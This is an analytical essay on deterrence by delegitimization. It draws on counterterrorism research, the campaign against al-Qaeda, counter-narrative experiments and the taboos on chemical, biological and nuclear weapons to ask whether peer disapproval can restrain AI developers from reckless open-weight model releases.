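# Deterrence by Delegitimization and Norm-Based Restraint Among AI Developers

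## What deterrence by delegitimization means

Deterrence by delegitimization is the attempt to prevent an act by eroding the standing and the moral, religious or professional justification that the people who commit it rely on. Scholars of counterterrorism developed the idea in the decade after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when governments wanted leverage over groups that had no borders or capital city to defend. AI developers pose a similar problem. Many firms, university groups, volunteers and anonymous individuals can publish or modify a capable AI model. No single authority governs them all, and a government that wanted to threaten each of them would first have to find them. But most of them have an audience, such as colleagues, employers, users or admirers on a forum. The open question is when disapproval from such audiences will hold a developer back from a dangerous release,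 and when it will do nothing or make things worse.

### Punishment, denial and delegitimization

Deterrence means changing what someone expects to result from an act so that they decide against it. In his conference paper *Global Counterterrorism*, Wilner (2008) takes the two classic forms of deterrence from Glenn Snyder, a theorist of nuclear strategy.

Deterrence by punishment means preventing an act by threatening to harm whoever does it. When North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, President George W. Bush warned that he would hold the country fully accountable if it passed such weapons to terrorists. In AI, an example would be a law that fines a company for releasing a powerful model without safety tests.

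Deterrence by denial means preventing an act by making it unlikely to succeed or bring a benefit. New York's police search bags at random on the subway, and a bomber with few resources may not want to use them on an attempt that a search could stop. A website that scanned every uploaded model and removed dangerous ones within minutes would similarly deter a developer who wanted downloads.

Wilner illustrates delegitimization by imagining a suicide bomber whose family and friends call him a monstrous coward instead of celebrating him as a warrior. The next volunteer, who values their respect, might reconsider. The equivalent in AI is researchers who stop inviting, citing or working with a laboratory after it publishes a model recklessly, and who say they would do so again. Such a loss, imposed by peers rather than by law, is a reputational sanction.

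### The search for leverage after 2001

Wilner, borrowing a phrase from the political scientist Richard Betts, writes that terrorists lack a "return address", meaning something of value against which a state can retaliate. The Bush administration's 2002 National Security Strategy gave up on traditional deterrence against an enemy "whose most potent protection is statelessness". Others thought this premature. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005) examined the reasons critics of deterrence gave for calling terrorists undeterrable and argued, with evidence from the southern Philippines, that coercion can work even on highly motivated groups.

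The Pentagon's research agency asked analysts at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, what members of al-Qaeda held dear and how the United States might put it at risk. In *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, Davis and Jenkins (2002) considered each type of participant separately. Osama bin Laden might feel he had nothing to lose, but his wealthy financiers had comfortable lives, families and prestige to lose, and the religious leaders who lent their support valued power and status. For each type, Davis and Jenkins listed possible levers, some of which involved no force, such as discrediting the cause within Islam or bringing dishonour on those who paid for it. They also argued that it was better to ask whom a given effort might influence, under what circumstances, and to do or refrain from what, than to ask whether al-Qaeda "can be deterred".

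They wrote that it would be "both ahistorical and naive" to imagine that anyone could easily stigmatize terrorism out of existence, especially where people see no better instrument for pursuing their aims. They had somewhat more hope for taboos (norms so strong that people hardly consider breaking them, whatever the gain) than for stigma. Societies have established, lost and re-established taboos against mass killing, but they did not find that record very encouraging either.

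Sin (2024), in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, credits Wilner's 2011 article *Deterring the Undeterrable* with turning these suggestions into a distinct form of deterrence. A group needs recruits, money and shelter, which it gets from people who think its violence is justified. Anyone those people trust can therefore threaten this support by disputing the justification. Leaders who expect this have a reason to hold back before they lose any supporters. Long and Wilner (2014), in *Delegitimizing al-Qaida*, applied the theory to the story al-Qaeda uses to recruit, and Wilner returned to the theory in *Deterrence by De-legitimization in the Information Environment* (2024).

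### The objection that this is only persuasion

A reader of the older literature may well object that this is persuasion under a military name. In the standard account, which Wilner himself sets out, the deterrer defines the unacceptable act, communicates a commitment to punish it, has the means to do so and shows resolve. Often nobody has threatened a computer scientist who decides not to publish a model because her colleagues would think less of her. Davis and Jenkins distinguished persuasion from deterrence. Their ladder of influence places persuading and dissuading below deterring by threat. They concluded that deterrence was too narrow a concept to organize the fight against terrorism, and preferred to speak of influence.

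Wilner calls that distinction misleading. He argues that deterrence has always meant influencing what opponents expect to gain and lose, and that they have always cared about more than territory, including prestige, cohesion and religious legitimacy, which a deterrer can also put at risk. This is a fair reply, but it fits poorly with the same paper's claim that September 11 was not a failure of deterrence because the United States had issued no credible threat and al-Qaeda had received none. If deterrence requires a threat to be both sent and received, much of the disapproval among scientists does not count as deterrence.

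Condemnation can restrain a developer in two ways. It may persuade her that the release is wrong, in which case she would hold back even if nobody could ever find out. Or it may leave her opinion of the release unchanged but convince her that people she cares about will think less of her. Holding back for that reason is deterrence in the ordinary sense, even if the threat is tacit and she learned of it by watching how her colleagues treated somebody else. Persuasion and deterrence mix in practice, but anonymity helps to separate them. A developer who can publish under a false name will do so if she fears only for her standing, but not if she has come to think the release is wrong.

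Like any threat, delegitimization deters only if the target believes that restraint will spare it the punishment. Moral criticism tends to neglect this condition. Wilner raises it as a difficulty for the campaign against al-Qaeda, whose leaders had little reason to think the United States would stop hunting them if they stopped attacking. Similarly, a laboratory that expects the same contempt whether it releases a model carefully or carelessly has no reputational reason to be careful.

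### Deterring a tactic and deterring a strategy

It also matters whether critics are trying to deter terrorism as a tactic or as a strategy. In Sin's terms, deterring it as a tactic means preventing a specific kind of attack on a specific kind of target. Deterring it as a strategy means getting a group to give up terrorism as its main way of pursuing its goals, or keeping it from starting. The same measure, such as killing a member of the group, can serve either purpose. In Sin's example, if a state kills a bombmaker, the group may switch from bombs to small arms. If the state kills the leader who argued hardest for violence, the remaining leaders may consider a different course.

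For AI, the tactical aim would be to stop one kind of release, such as the publication of a model that gives real help in making a pathogen. The strategic aim would be to stop the reckless habit of publishing first and testing later or never. A condemnation of one kind of release is easier to state, and violations are easier to detect. But it invites the sort of substitution that Sin describes. A laboratory that stops publishing a model's files might instead sell barely monitored access to the same model. It might also publish a slightly weaker model, which may be all its critics wanted.

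For the more ambitious aim, Sin would rely mainly on incentives, with threats in support. The defender has to show the group an alternative that the group itself would prefer. For developers, this means careful release has to bring them something they want, such as users, jobs or the respect of other engineers.

### Open weights, model hubs and the missing return address

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model responds. A company that keeps the file on its own servers and lets customers send in requests can watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model altogether. A company that publishes the file, making the model open-weight, gives up most of this control. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it by fine-tuning, a short round of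 further training that costs a small fraction of the original. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, even if a serious danger comes to light a month later.

Many of these files reach the public through model hubs, websites where developers publish and download models. The best known is Hugging Face, where opening an account takes little more than an email address. Hubs also give developers an audience. Each model's page on Hugging Face shows which account posted the model, how often people have downloaded it and how many have marked it as a favourite.

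To punish a reckless release, a government has to identify the person responsible, find a court with power over them and tie the harm to what they did. Any of these steps can fail. The uploader may be a pseudonym in an unknown country. One group may train a model, a second fine-tune it and a third blend it with another model before someone else uses the result to cause harm. This is the return-address problem again, but it applies to only part of the field, because large companies have offices, bank accounts and lawyers, and the law can reach them. The case for relying on reputation is strongest for the diffuse developers whom the law cannot easily reach.

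A state can also pressure the hub. Sin describes this as indirect or triangular deterrence, in which the defender pressures a third party with influence over the real target. This is promising because there are far fewer hubs than uploaders, but deleting a page from a hub does not remove the copies that people have already made.

### How disapproval becomes a norm

Disapproval from one critic does a developer little harm, but it does much more once the people around the developer share it and expect one another to act on it. At that point there is a norm, which Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. They studied norms among states and divide the life of a norm into stages.

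In the first stage, emergence, committed individuals known as norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others that an ordinary practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, the Swiss banker who helped found the Red Cross, had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs always have to compete with an existing norm. For open-weight AI, that norm is strong because scientists and programmers have long regarded sharing their work as a virtue, and outsiders can indeed inspect open models and build on them.

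If enough actors accept the norm, it reaches a tipping point, which Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively put at no less than about a third of all states. Twenty countries adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more did in the next twenty years. The tipping point is followed by a cascade, in which actors conform even without pressure at home because they want others to regard them as legitimate, they want to belong, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. In the last stage, internalization, which many norms never reach, people stop debating the norm and follow it more or less automatically. Much of this internalization happens through professional training, which is why doctors and soldiers come out of it with such different reflexes.

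The one-third figure probably does not carry over to AI developers, because states are few, permanent and easy to count, while nobody knows how many people could publish a dangerous model. The idea of a critical state, one without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose, is more useful. The norm against land mines spread although the United States refused to sign the treaty, and it still did good because every country that gave up mines meant fewer mines. But a single holdout with the means to release a particular dangerous model can defeat the purpose of a norm against releasing it, which is the root of the unilateralist's curse. Every capable developer is therefore critical, including those with no colleagues whose disapproval might restrain them.

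Restraint is also hard to observe, because a decision not to publish a model leaves little trace and may have had nothing to do with reputation. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest looking for justifications, since people explain themselves when they recognize a norm. American officials felt obliged to justify keeping mines in Korea, which they would not have done if they had recognized no norm against mines. Similarly, a developer's stated reason for releasing a model without tests is weak evidence of a norm in favour of testing, while a developer who sees nothing to explain has probably never felt such a norm.

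### A decision rule with audiences

A small piece of arithmetic shows why the same condemnation can stop one developer and not another. The rule is a toy, made up here for illustration, and it comes from none of the theorists above. Suppose a developer releases a model when

V + S > K

where V is the private value of the release to the developer, K is the expected legal and practical cost, and S is the social return. To get S, take each audience, multiply how much the developer cares about it by its approval (+1 for approval, −1 for disapproval), and add up the results. Punishment works by raising K, denial mostly by lowering V, and delegitimization by lowering S.

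If V = 2 and K = 1, a developer with no audience releases because V exceeds K. Now suppose the developer has two audiences. Professional peers condemn the release, and a defiant online forum applauds it.

| Developer | Weight on peers (−1) | Weight on forum (+1) | S | V + S | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares mostly about peers | 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 | No release |
| Cares mostly about the forum | 1 | 3 | +2 | 4 | Release |

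The peers' words and the forum's applause are the same in both cases, but the weight the developer gives each group's opinion is swapped. Critics can choose whether to condemn a developer, but they have much less control over how much the developer cares about them. A university researcher who needs references and invitations probably resembles the first row, and a pseudonymous uploader whose only reputation is on the forum resembles the second.

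In the second row, condemnation has no effect because the developer would have released the model anyway. But condemnation can do harm if the forum applauds only because respectable people are upset. Suppose a developer has the second row's weights but a private value of only 0.5. If its peers keep quiet, the forum takes no interest, S is zero, and the developer doesn't release the model, because 0.5 is less than 1. If its peers condemn the plan, the forum cheers, S rises to +2, and the total of 2.5 is enough for the developer to release it. Davis and Jenkins saw a similar danger in counterterrorism, where a policy of toughness alone can make heroes of men whom their own public would otherwise repudiate. This can happen even without reactance, the urge to do something because others seem to forbid it, which would also raise V.

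## The campaign to discredit al-Qaida

Wilner and his colleagues built the theory of delegitimization around al-Qaida, whose history seems to support it. Between 2005 and 2011 the group lost much of the sympathy it had enjoyed among Muslims, though Western messaging had little to do with this. Al-Qaida was also losing a war in Iraq during part of that period, so it takes some work to separate the effects of its lost standing from those of the war.

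### The story and its weak points

Long and Wilner begin with what they call al-Qaeda's metanarrative, a large story that gives smaller events their meaning and, they argue, enables the group to recruit. It opens with the life of the Prophet Muhammad, who faced hostile Meccans, warring tribes and disloyal followers, and had to fight. Any Muslim could accept this part of the story, but al-Qaeda adds that the West is besieging Muslims today. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, a research institute at the US Military Academy, the story leaves believers with two options, surrender or fight, and some will inevitably fight.

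The argument is that disputing al-Qaeda's justifications for its attacks can drive away supporters and make its leaders more cautious. Al-Qaeda is vulnerable on suicide bombing because Islamic law largely treats suicide as a sin, so the group has to explain why its bombers' deaths are acceptable. Wilner writes in his chapter of Ouellet, D'Agata and Stewart's *Deterrence in the 21st Century* that if the explanation fails, people who support such attacks risk their own religious credentials. Critics who use the group's own language and reasoning may therefore reach people who would ignore a foreign government. The group's leaders may then change course out of what Long and Wilner call a "fear of narrative collapse".

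Only the last of these steps deters the leaders. The earlier steps could all succeed and still leave the leaders just as violent, though with fewer people to send on attacks.

Some parts of al-Qaeda's story are easier to attack than others. The religious permission can be challenged on legal grounds, and Kamolnick (2012), in *Delegitimizing Al-Qaeda*, built a case against the group from the Islamic law of jihad. Anyone who can offer a believable "third way" can challenge the forced choice between surrender and fighting. *Countering Radicalization and Recruitment to Al-Qaeda*, a US Army War College paper, concentrates on two claims of fact: that the United States is at war with Islam, and that al-Qaeda defends Muslims. For the first, the paper recommends that Washington examine how its own policies affect Muslims, since a rebuttal won't persuade people who can see evidence for the claim on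 the news. The second was the easiest to attack because al-Qaeda's own bombs kept killing Muslims.

Many recruits may have joined for reasons other than an argument, which is a difficulty for the whole approach. In *Why Youth Join al-Qaeda*, Venhaus drew on interviews and personal histories of 2,032 foreign fighters and concluded that young men mostly sought out the movement themselves. They had an unmet need to define who they were, and al-Qaeda offered them a heroic role, which a ruling on the legality of suicide attacks doesn't replace.

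### How al-Qaeda lost its admirers

In July 2005 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the Jordanian who ran its branch in Iraq. Zarqawi's men were bombing Shia civilians and filming themselves beheading hostages. Zawahiri objected that ordinary Muslims would never accept the videos, and said the hostages could be shot instead. He also warned Zarqawi not to "be deceived by the praise of some of the zealous young men" (quoted in War on the Rocks). Atiyah Abd al-Rahman, another senior figure, sent a similar appeal for moderation. In *Crushed in the Shadows*, Brahimi (2010) thinks there is reason to believe that Osama bin Laden was also disturbed, because the slaughter of Muslims was losing him the war of ideas.

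Zarqawi was not restrained, and on 9 November 2005 his suicide bombers attacked three hotels in Amman, Jordan, killing about sixty people, many of them guests at a wedding. Jordanians marched against him, and members of his clan bought newspaper advertisements to disown him. Zarqawi released a recording insisting that he had not meant to bomb a wedding. He thought he had something to explain, which is a sign that he recognized a norm by the test Finnemore and Sikkink propose.

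The Pew Research Center surveyed Jordan in the spring before the bombings and again the following spring. The share of Jordanians who expressed at least some confidence in bin Laden to do the right thing in world affairs fell from about 60 percent in 2005 to 24 percent in 2006. The share who thought suicide bombing and similar violence against civilians was often or sometimes justified in defence of Islam fell from 57 to 29 percent. Some respondents may have grown warier of praising bin Laden to a stranger while the police were hunting his followers, but that seems unlikely to account for a drop of this size.

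Bombings elsewhere had a similar effect. The American Interest's *Ending al-Qaeda* (2011) attributes the general fall in Muslim support to al-Qaeda's tactics in Iraq, which overwhelmingly killed Muslims, and adds that its operatives murdered Muslims in Jordan, Tunisia and Morocco. A group that had promised to defend Muslims now seemed to be at war with them. This is good evidence that a violent group can lose its legitimacy quickly, but poor evidence that its enemies can cause the loss, because al-Qaeda did most of the damage itself.

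Criticism from other jihadists came later. Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, an Egyptian also known as Dr. Fadl, had led Egyptian Islamic Jihad before Zawahiri did, and militants had trained on his books. In November 2007, while he was in an Egyptian prison, newspapers serialized a new book in which he argued that much of what al-Qaida did broke the rules of jihad. He wrote, for instance, that a Muslim who enters a country on a visa has accepted a promise of safety and owes his hosts the same. Zawahiri, who had already asked sarcastically whether Egyptian prison cells now had fax machines, wrote a book-length reply, which suggests he expected some people to take the criticism seriously.

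In September 2009 imprisoned leaders of the Libyan Islamic Fighting Group, which had tried to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, published *Corrective Studies*, a book of more than 400 pages. They gave up their armed campaign against the Libyan state and set out whom a fighter may never kill, including women, children, traders and priests. They still accepted jihad where foreigners had invaded Muslim land, which probably helped the book with readers who would have rejected a pacifist one. But they wrote it in Gaddafi's custody, and his government later released many of the group's members, so anyone who wanted to dismiss the book had an easy reason to. It is hard to say how many militants the book turned away.

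Western governments played a smaller part in discrediting al-Qaida. Gregg (2010) wrote that the United States had put comparatively little money, manpower or strategy into countering the group's ideology. Jordanian opinion of al-Qaida had collapsed four years earlier. Most of the campaigns that researchers have evaluated came later still and mainly targeted the Islamic State (ISIS), which grew out of Zarqawi's organization.

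### What the experiments found

Experiments are the best way to find out whether a deliberate message can do what the Amman bombings did by accident. Most of them test counter-narratives, messages that challenge the story an extremist group tells. *Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy, Doody and colleagues, 2020) covers nineteen studies that compared a counter-narrative with some other condition. Twelve were randomized, and eleven of those could be pooled. In the pooled trials, people who received a counter-narrative scored 0.38 standard deviations lower on risk factors for radicalization than those who did not (95 percent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). This is a small effect, and means roughly that the average person who got the message scored lower than 65 percent of those who didn't. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates the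 practice as effective, lists the effect as 0.23, which is the lower bound of the review's interval, not its estimate. In the seven studies without a control group, which measured the same people before and after, the change was 0.05 and could easily have been chance.

The trials' choice of outcomes is a bigger problem than the size of the effect, because the "risk factors" they measured were mostly hostility toward another group. Israeli teenagers read about Poles who had helped Jews during the Holocaust, for example, and American students read a newspaper article about successful Black entrepreneurs. Few of these people can have been close to joining an armed group. Only three studies measured anything that Carthy and colleagues could count as intent to act violently. One asked Americans whether they supported military action in Muslim countries, and the other two asked people whether they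 agreed with extremist statements. None of the three found an effect, and Carthy and colleagues call this evidence sparse and discouraging.

One result in the review suggests that a message can improve people's own opinion of a group while worsening their impression of what others think of it. Researchers showed American students film and television clips of Muslims helping their neighbours. The students became more willing to have Muslims close to them, for example as lodgers, but also more likely to think that most people look down on Muslims. Deterrence by loss of standing depends on this second kind of belief, about what other people think.

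Laboratory studies don't show who would choose to watch such a message. In *A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns targeting terrorism*, Treacy, Reed and Glazzard (2024) collected thirty evaluations of twenty-five campaigns that had run in public or were intended to. They rated twenty-one of the evaluations as low quality, eight as moderate and one as high. Many relied on counts of views, likes and comments. One campaign that used testimony from ISIS defectors recorded almost 1.7 million views, but people watched only about 8 percent of the video on average. The campaign was aimed at Sunnis, but most of the comments came from Shia Muslims, whom ISIS was trying to kill.

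Only three of the thirty evaluations tried to measure a change in attitudes toward extremism or extremist groups. Two found no significant difference, and the third found some improvement and some worsening. No evaluation measured behaviour. The single high-quality study, Bilali's 2022 trial of a drama, found that listeners were slightly less inclined to justify violence and more willing to work with the police (63 percent against 58 percent), but their attitudes to extremism did not shift. Treacy and colleagues still see some merit in such campaigns as part of a wider effort. Their evidence is consistent with that view but gives governments little reason to expect fewer attacks.

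Very few researchers have tried to reach people who already sympathize. Speckhard, Shajkovci and colleagues (2017) found 77 Albanian Facebook accounts that endorsed or promoted ISIS material and aimed three video counter-narratives at them. They could count the people who engaged with the videos, but acknowledged that they could not easily tell whether the videos had any effect.

*Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?* (Bélanger, Nisa and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 886 American Muslims. They were randomly assigned to read either a neutral text about political systems or one of nine short messages against ISIS, each pairing one of three speakers with one of three arguments. Participants then rated statements such as "I would consider joining this group" on a seven-point scale. Overall, the messages reduced support slightly (a standardized coefficient of −0.107).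 Only two of the nine reduced it significantly on their own: a defector describing ISIS leaders as selfish liars, and an imam describing the suffering of civilians.

Bélanger and colleagues also measured need for closure, a preference for firm answers over ambiguity, which earlier research had linked to radical views. They report that five of the nine messages backfired among people who scored high on this measure, and they attribute this to reactance.

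| Argument against ISIS | US government | Imam | ISIS defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes civilians suffer | No clear effect | Backfired | Backfired |
| Its leaders lie and exploit people | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| The Quran condemns killing | Backfired | Backfired | Backfired |

The religious argument, which was closest to what Long and Wilner recommend, did worst. Bélanger and colleagues conclude that governments should avoid counter-narratives, or at least use them only after careful thought.

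That is more than the experiment can support. It measured need for closure with two questions, about enjoying a structured life and disliking unpredictable situations, and many people with no interest in jihad would answer yes to both. All nine comparisons also used the same control group of roughly ninety people. If that group was unusual by chance, several messages would seem to backfire together, so the five results are not independent. The sample is also strange. Half the participants had completed a postgraduate degree, yet average support for ISIS was 3.03 out of 7, high enough to raise doubts about how carefully the online survey panel was reading. Backfire is still a real possibility and deserves a better test. In a later trial by Bélanger's group, summarized by Treacy and colleagues, one set of viewers showed less reactance than the control group and another showed more.

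### Why members restrain each other better than outsiders do

Militant groups usually commit less violence than they could. Joel Busher, Donald Holbrook and Graham Macklin examined why in *The Internal Brakes on Violent Escalation* (2019), a study of jihadists, the British extreme right and British animal-liberation activists. They found that members told each other that a milder tactic would work better, that some targets were morally off limits, or that "we are not that kind of group". Members also took a less hostile view of their enemies, and sometimes built organizations that made unplanned violence less likely.

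Outsiders can say some of these things, but rarely with the same force. Zawahiri's letter argues that beheading videos would lose the war, which is persuasive only from someone who wants to win it. A militant who hears the same argument from an American official can reasonably suspect that the official wants al-Qaida to make mistakes. Members also learn about plans before an attack and can refuse to supply the explosives, while outsiders can usually only condemn the attack afterwards.

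A critic's experience inside the movement matters more than his learning. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Success of the Meta-Narrative* describes how jihadists have claimed authority by putting deeds above words. Mohammed Siddique Khan, who led the London bombings of July 2005, expressed contempt for Muslim scholars in Britain. Sayyid Imam could not be dismissed in quite the same way, because he had led a militant organization and had been Zawahiri's colleague.

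Evidence from public campaigns weakly supports the same conclusion. In five of the studies that Treacy and colleagues reviewed, viewers were angry at or suspicious of whoever was behind the campaign. Former extremists and their relatives mostly came across as authentic, although some viewers thought the defectors stupid, weak or lacking in remorse. A defector knows the group from the inside but has given up any power within it, and in Bélanger and colleagues' experiment the defector was the most effective speaker, ahead of the imam and the government. But the differences were modest, and the choice of argument mattered more than the choice of speaker.

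Among AI developers, the nearest equivalent of a defector is a former employee who warns the public about a laboratory. A colleague who still reviews the code and wants the project to succeed has more ways to stop a bad release than a former employee, and is harder to dismiss as an enemy.

Insiders also fail, as they did with Zarqawi. He had his own fighters and a following that loved the videos, while Zawahiri was in hiding far away and could do little except write to him. Zarqawi corresponds to the second developer in the toy rule above, for whom the forum counts more than his peers. Zawahiri seems to have understood this, since he spent part of his letter trying to persuade Zarqawi to care less about his followers' approval.

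### Defeat in Iraq and the rise of the Islamic State

Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq suffered a heavy defeat between 2007 and 2009. It is hard to tell how much lost legitimacy contributed, because the United States had also killed Zarqawi in 2006 and sent some 30,000 extra troops in 2007, and Sunni tribes had taken up arms against the group with American backing. From 2008, a sharp increase in drone strikes also weakened al-Qaeda's central leadership.

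Jordanian opinion of the group collapsed by the spring of 2006, before its military defeat, so the defeat cannot have caused the collapse. But in August 2006, after nine months of disgrace in Jordan, an American intelligence assessment quoted in War on the Rocks still described the group as the "dominant organization of influence" in Anbar, the large Sunni province that borders Jordan. Most likely, the group's brutality gave the tribes a reason to turn on it, and American troops gave them a chance of surviving if they did. If so, neither would have been enough alone, and nobody can say how much each contributed to the defeat.

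The Islamic State is harder for the theory to explain. It was the same Iraqi organization under a new name, and it published the kind of beheading videos that Zawahiri had said would repel Muslims. In 2014 it declared a caliphate. Bélanger and colleagues cite estimates that up to 30,000 foreigners joined it and that more than 60 jihadist movements in 30 countries pledged allegiance to it. Critical Threats' *America's Real Enemy* (2017) attributes the wider revival of jihadist groups to the wars that followed the Arab uprisings of 2011. Sunni communities felt threatened by Shia forces, Kurds, Russia and others, and turned to whoever offered to defend them. People who fear for their lives may accept a protector they would otherwise be ashamed of.

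Thirty thousand recruits are a tiny fraction of the world's Muslims, so support for al-Qaida could fall by half or more in every survey without changing the minds of the few who might go and fight. Some of those few may have liked Zarqawi's videos. Similarly, a norm among AI developers could gain wide support without changing the minds of the holdouts.

Al-Qaeda did become more careful. The Hudson Institute's *How al-Qaeda Survived the Islamic State Challenge* describes the Iraqi branch's record as a black mark on the group's reputation and traces how al-Qaeda chose to be more covert and discreet just as its rival was winning attention through spectacle. In 2013 Zawahiri issued guidelines that told fighters to avoid bombing mosques, markets and other places where Muslims gather. A few months later al-Qaeda publicly disowned its former Iraqi branch. This is the best evidence in this case that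 fear of losing support can restrain a violent group. But the fear restrained only a tactic, and al-Qaeda kept terrorism as its strategy. According to the Hudson Institute, the caution also helped al-Qaeda outlast the challenge and become stronger than it had been in 2014, contrary to what the critics who shamed it wanted.

Better evidence could separate the effect of lost legitimacy from that of military pressure. If al-Qaeda was only running out of men and money, its attacks of every kind should have fallen together. If it feared for its standing, attacks on Muslim civilians should have fallen further than attacks on soldiers, including in branches that were under no new military pressure. A count of volunteers would have to cover all jihadist groups, because a recruit who rejects al-Qaeda and joins the Islamic State has still joined a jihadist group. For the recantations, researchers could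 compare militants who had access to the *Corrective Studies* with similar militants who did not. The strongest evidence would be internal letters in which a commander who had the bombers, the explosives and a target called off an attack because of what Muslims would think. Zawahiri's letter shows that he feared losing Muslim support, but Zarqawi bombed the hotels four months after it was written.

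## The taboos on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

Zarqawi could ignore Zawahiri because his followers enjoyed what he did, but a government that gasses civilians or drops a nuclear bomb can expect few admirers. Most governments that own such weapons have not used them for decades. This restraint is about the most encouraging precedent for the hope that AI developers will one day find a reckless release unthinkable, though scholars dispute how much of it comes from shame.

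### How poison gas became unacceptable

The taboo on gas began in 1899, when delegates to a conference at The Hague agreed not to use shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had yet developed such shells. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, argue that this almost idle declaration made the later bans possible, because diplomats could present each of them as a restatement of an old rule. The declaration did not stop Germany from releasing chlorine from cylinders in the trenches during the First World War. Germany said this was no crueller than shattering soldiers with howitzers.

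After World War I, chemical companies in the United States and Britain wanted tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to avoid being shut down in peacetime. Both frightened the public by greatly exaggerating what gas would do in the next war. Opponents of gas were telling much the same stories, so nobody contradicted them, and the campaign backfired. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts recommended treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, pushed through a ban on any first use instead. That treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but allowed countries to keep making and storing them.

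Price and Tannenwald conclude that the taboo on gas owes more to politics and luck than to the properties of gas. Soldiers can protect themselves against gas better than against most other modern weapons. Fear of retaliation helps to explain why European armies did not use gas on each other in the Second World War, but not why the United States did not use it in the Pacific, where it had no such retaliation to fear and was fighting Japanese troops entrenched in caves. Armies on both sides were also unprepared for gas warfare. Price and Tannenwald trace much of this unpreparedness to law and public disgust, which had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price adds that people never got used to pictures of civilians choking on gas as they did to pictures of bombed cities.

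Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36 and argued that Ethiopia was not a civilized nation. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s, admitted this only in the last year of the war, and even then said it supported the general rule against chemical weapons. Neither government argued, as Germany had, that gas was a humane weapon.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went much further than the Geneva Protocol by forbidding members to make or keep chemical weapons and creating an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to check compliance. Inspection began only after most governments had come to regard gas as shameful. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2023.

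### The Soviet programme under the biological convention

Biological weapons were banned completely before chemical weapons were, but the ban never had inspectors. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbade its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, yet within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, which employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons.

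In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The story about the meat suggests that Soviet leaders understood the norm. They feared exposure, so they spent heavily on secrecy and continued the work. Secrecy also made the work more dangerous, since doctors in Sverdlovsk had to treat patients without knowing what had leaked. The stigma may still have helped deter the Soviet Union from using these weapons in a war, which it never did, although it had other reasons not to. An AI laboratory that expects contempt for a dangerous project could likewise continue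 it without telling anyone who might object. It would then lose the scrutiny of the outsiders most likely to notice a mistake.

### Eisenhower and the "tabu"

Nuclear weapons carried no special stigma at first. In August 1945, 85 percent of Americans polled approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki (Stanford News, 2017). By 1953, President Eisenhower wanted to use the bomb again but felt that he couldn't. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) reconstructs his attempt from National Security Council records.

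Dwight Eisenhower took office in January 1953 with the Korean War at a stalemate. The United States was no longer short of warheads, and it now had small atomic weapons for battlefield use. On 11 February he suggested to the National Security Council that the area around Kaesong, in Korea, would make a good target. John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, complained that the Soviet Union had set atomic weapons apart from all others, and he wanted to break down "this false distinction". On 31 March the two men agreed that they had to destroy "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons". Dulles conceded that with world opinion as it was, "we could not use an A-bomb".

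Eisenhower kept pressing, and in May he told his advisers to regard the bomb as simply another weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, doubted it would be much use inside Korea but thought it would be highly advantageous outside. On 20 May the council discussed a plan to attack China if the peace talks collapsed. American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions, then hit them with atomic weapons. Nobody at the meeting seems to have worried about the taboo on gas. The council approved the plan, but the Chinese accepted terms a few weeks later, so nobody had to carry it out.

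Neither Eisenhower nor Dulles thought that using the bomb was wrong. They hesitated to use it in Korea because they expected other people to think so, which makes this a fairly pure case of deterrence by loss of standing. Tannenwald points out that Eisenhower was arguing in private with his own advisers, so he was not bluffing for Moscow's benefit. But the deterrent was weak. It delayed a decision that the National Security Council seemed ready to take, and Tannenwald accepts that non-use in Korea was partly due to Chinese restraint. She claims that the taboo prevented casual use of the bomb and so gained time.

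Harry Truman, Eisenhower's predecessor, seems to have held back because of his own conscience, regardless of what the allies might have said. When the air force told him that only a nuclear weapon could destroy a large dam on the Yalu River, he refused to use one. He later wrote that he could not bring himself to order slaughter on such a scale.

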